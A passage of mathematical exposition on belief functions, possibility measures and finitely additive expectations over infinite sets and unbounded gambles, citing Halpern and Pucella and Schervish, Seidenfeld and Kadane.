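The characterisation of expected belief also holds with infinitely many worlds, but the formula with masses does not. The third capacity in the table satisfies every inclusion-exclusion inequality, yet no single event U can carry all its mass, because U would have to lie inside "at least n" for every n, and no non-empty event does. The uniform measure on the interval from 0 to 1 has a milder form of the problem. It satisfies the inequalities with equality, but no event can have positive mass. Dempster's construction works in this case. A countably additive probability on another space selects an event at random, and expected belief is the average of the infimum of X over the selected event. For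 the uniform measure, the selected event is a single point. The construction always gives a belief function that is continuous for shrinking events, so it cannot produce the third capacity, which is not.

With infinitely many worlds, the definition of a possibility measure becomes ambiguous. In their conference paper, Halpern and Pucella required the possibility of a union to be the supremum of the possibilities for any family of events. The journal version assumes finitely many worlds and states the maximum rule for two disjoint events, and it says that most of its results extend to infinite sets under suitable continuity assumptions. The two rules agree when there are finitely many worlds, but the fourth capacity in the table satisfies only the maximum rule. That rule holds because if a union of two events is infinite, at least one of the events must be infinite. The supremum rule fails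 because every single number has possibility 0, while their union W has possibility 1.

Continuity for growing events extends the maximum rule to countable families, but not to uncountable ones. For example, a set function on the real line that gives 0 to countable events and 1 to uncountable ones obeys the rule for every countable family, but every single point has possibility 0 while the whole line has possibility 1. Only the supremum rule for arbitrary families ensures that the possibilities of single worlds determine those of all events. The characterisation of expectation then needs the same rule for indicators. The conference paper uses a maximum in this rule, but it must be read as a supremum because there may be no world with possibility 1. For example, if W is the set of positive integers and each number k has possibility 1 − 1/k, then W has possibility 1 but no single number does.

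### Unbounded payoffs

Rounding a gamble to finitely many payoffs requires the gamble to be bounded. Without a bound, the probabilities of events no longer determine expectations. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) gives each positive integer k the probability 1/2ᵏ and considers the gamble X that pays k. The usual expectation of X is 2, but every larger price for X is also coherent.

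To see why, let φ(Y) be the limit of Y(k)/k for gambles Y where this limit exists. φ is linear and monotone, and it equals 0 for every bounded gamble and 1 for X. Adding 3φ to the usual expectation raises the price of X to 5 and changes no probability. φ is also a simple example of a linear functional that is not an integral with respect to any measure, even a finitely additive one. *Conglomerability and Finitely Additive Representations* (2015) credits Choquet with the fact that such functionals exist.

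Other gambles have no finite price. One that pays 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ has an expectation of at least n for every n, because its first n payoffs contribute 1 each. Schervish and colleagues interpret an infinite price as a willingness to buy at any finite price and to sell at none. Additivity then doesn't determine the price of the sum of a gamble worth ∞ and one worth −∞, and in one of their examples every real number is a coherent price for such a sum.
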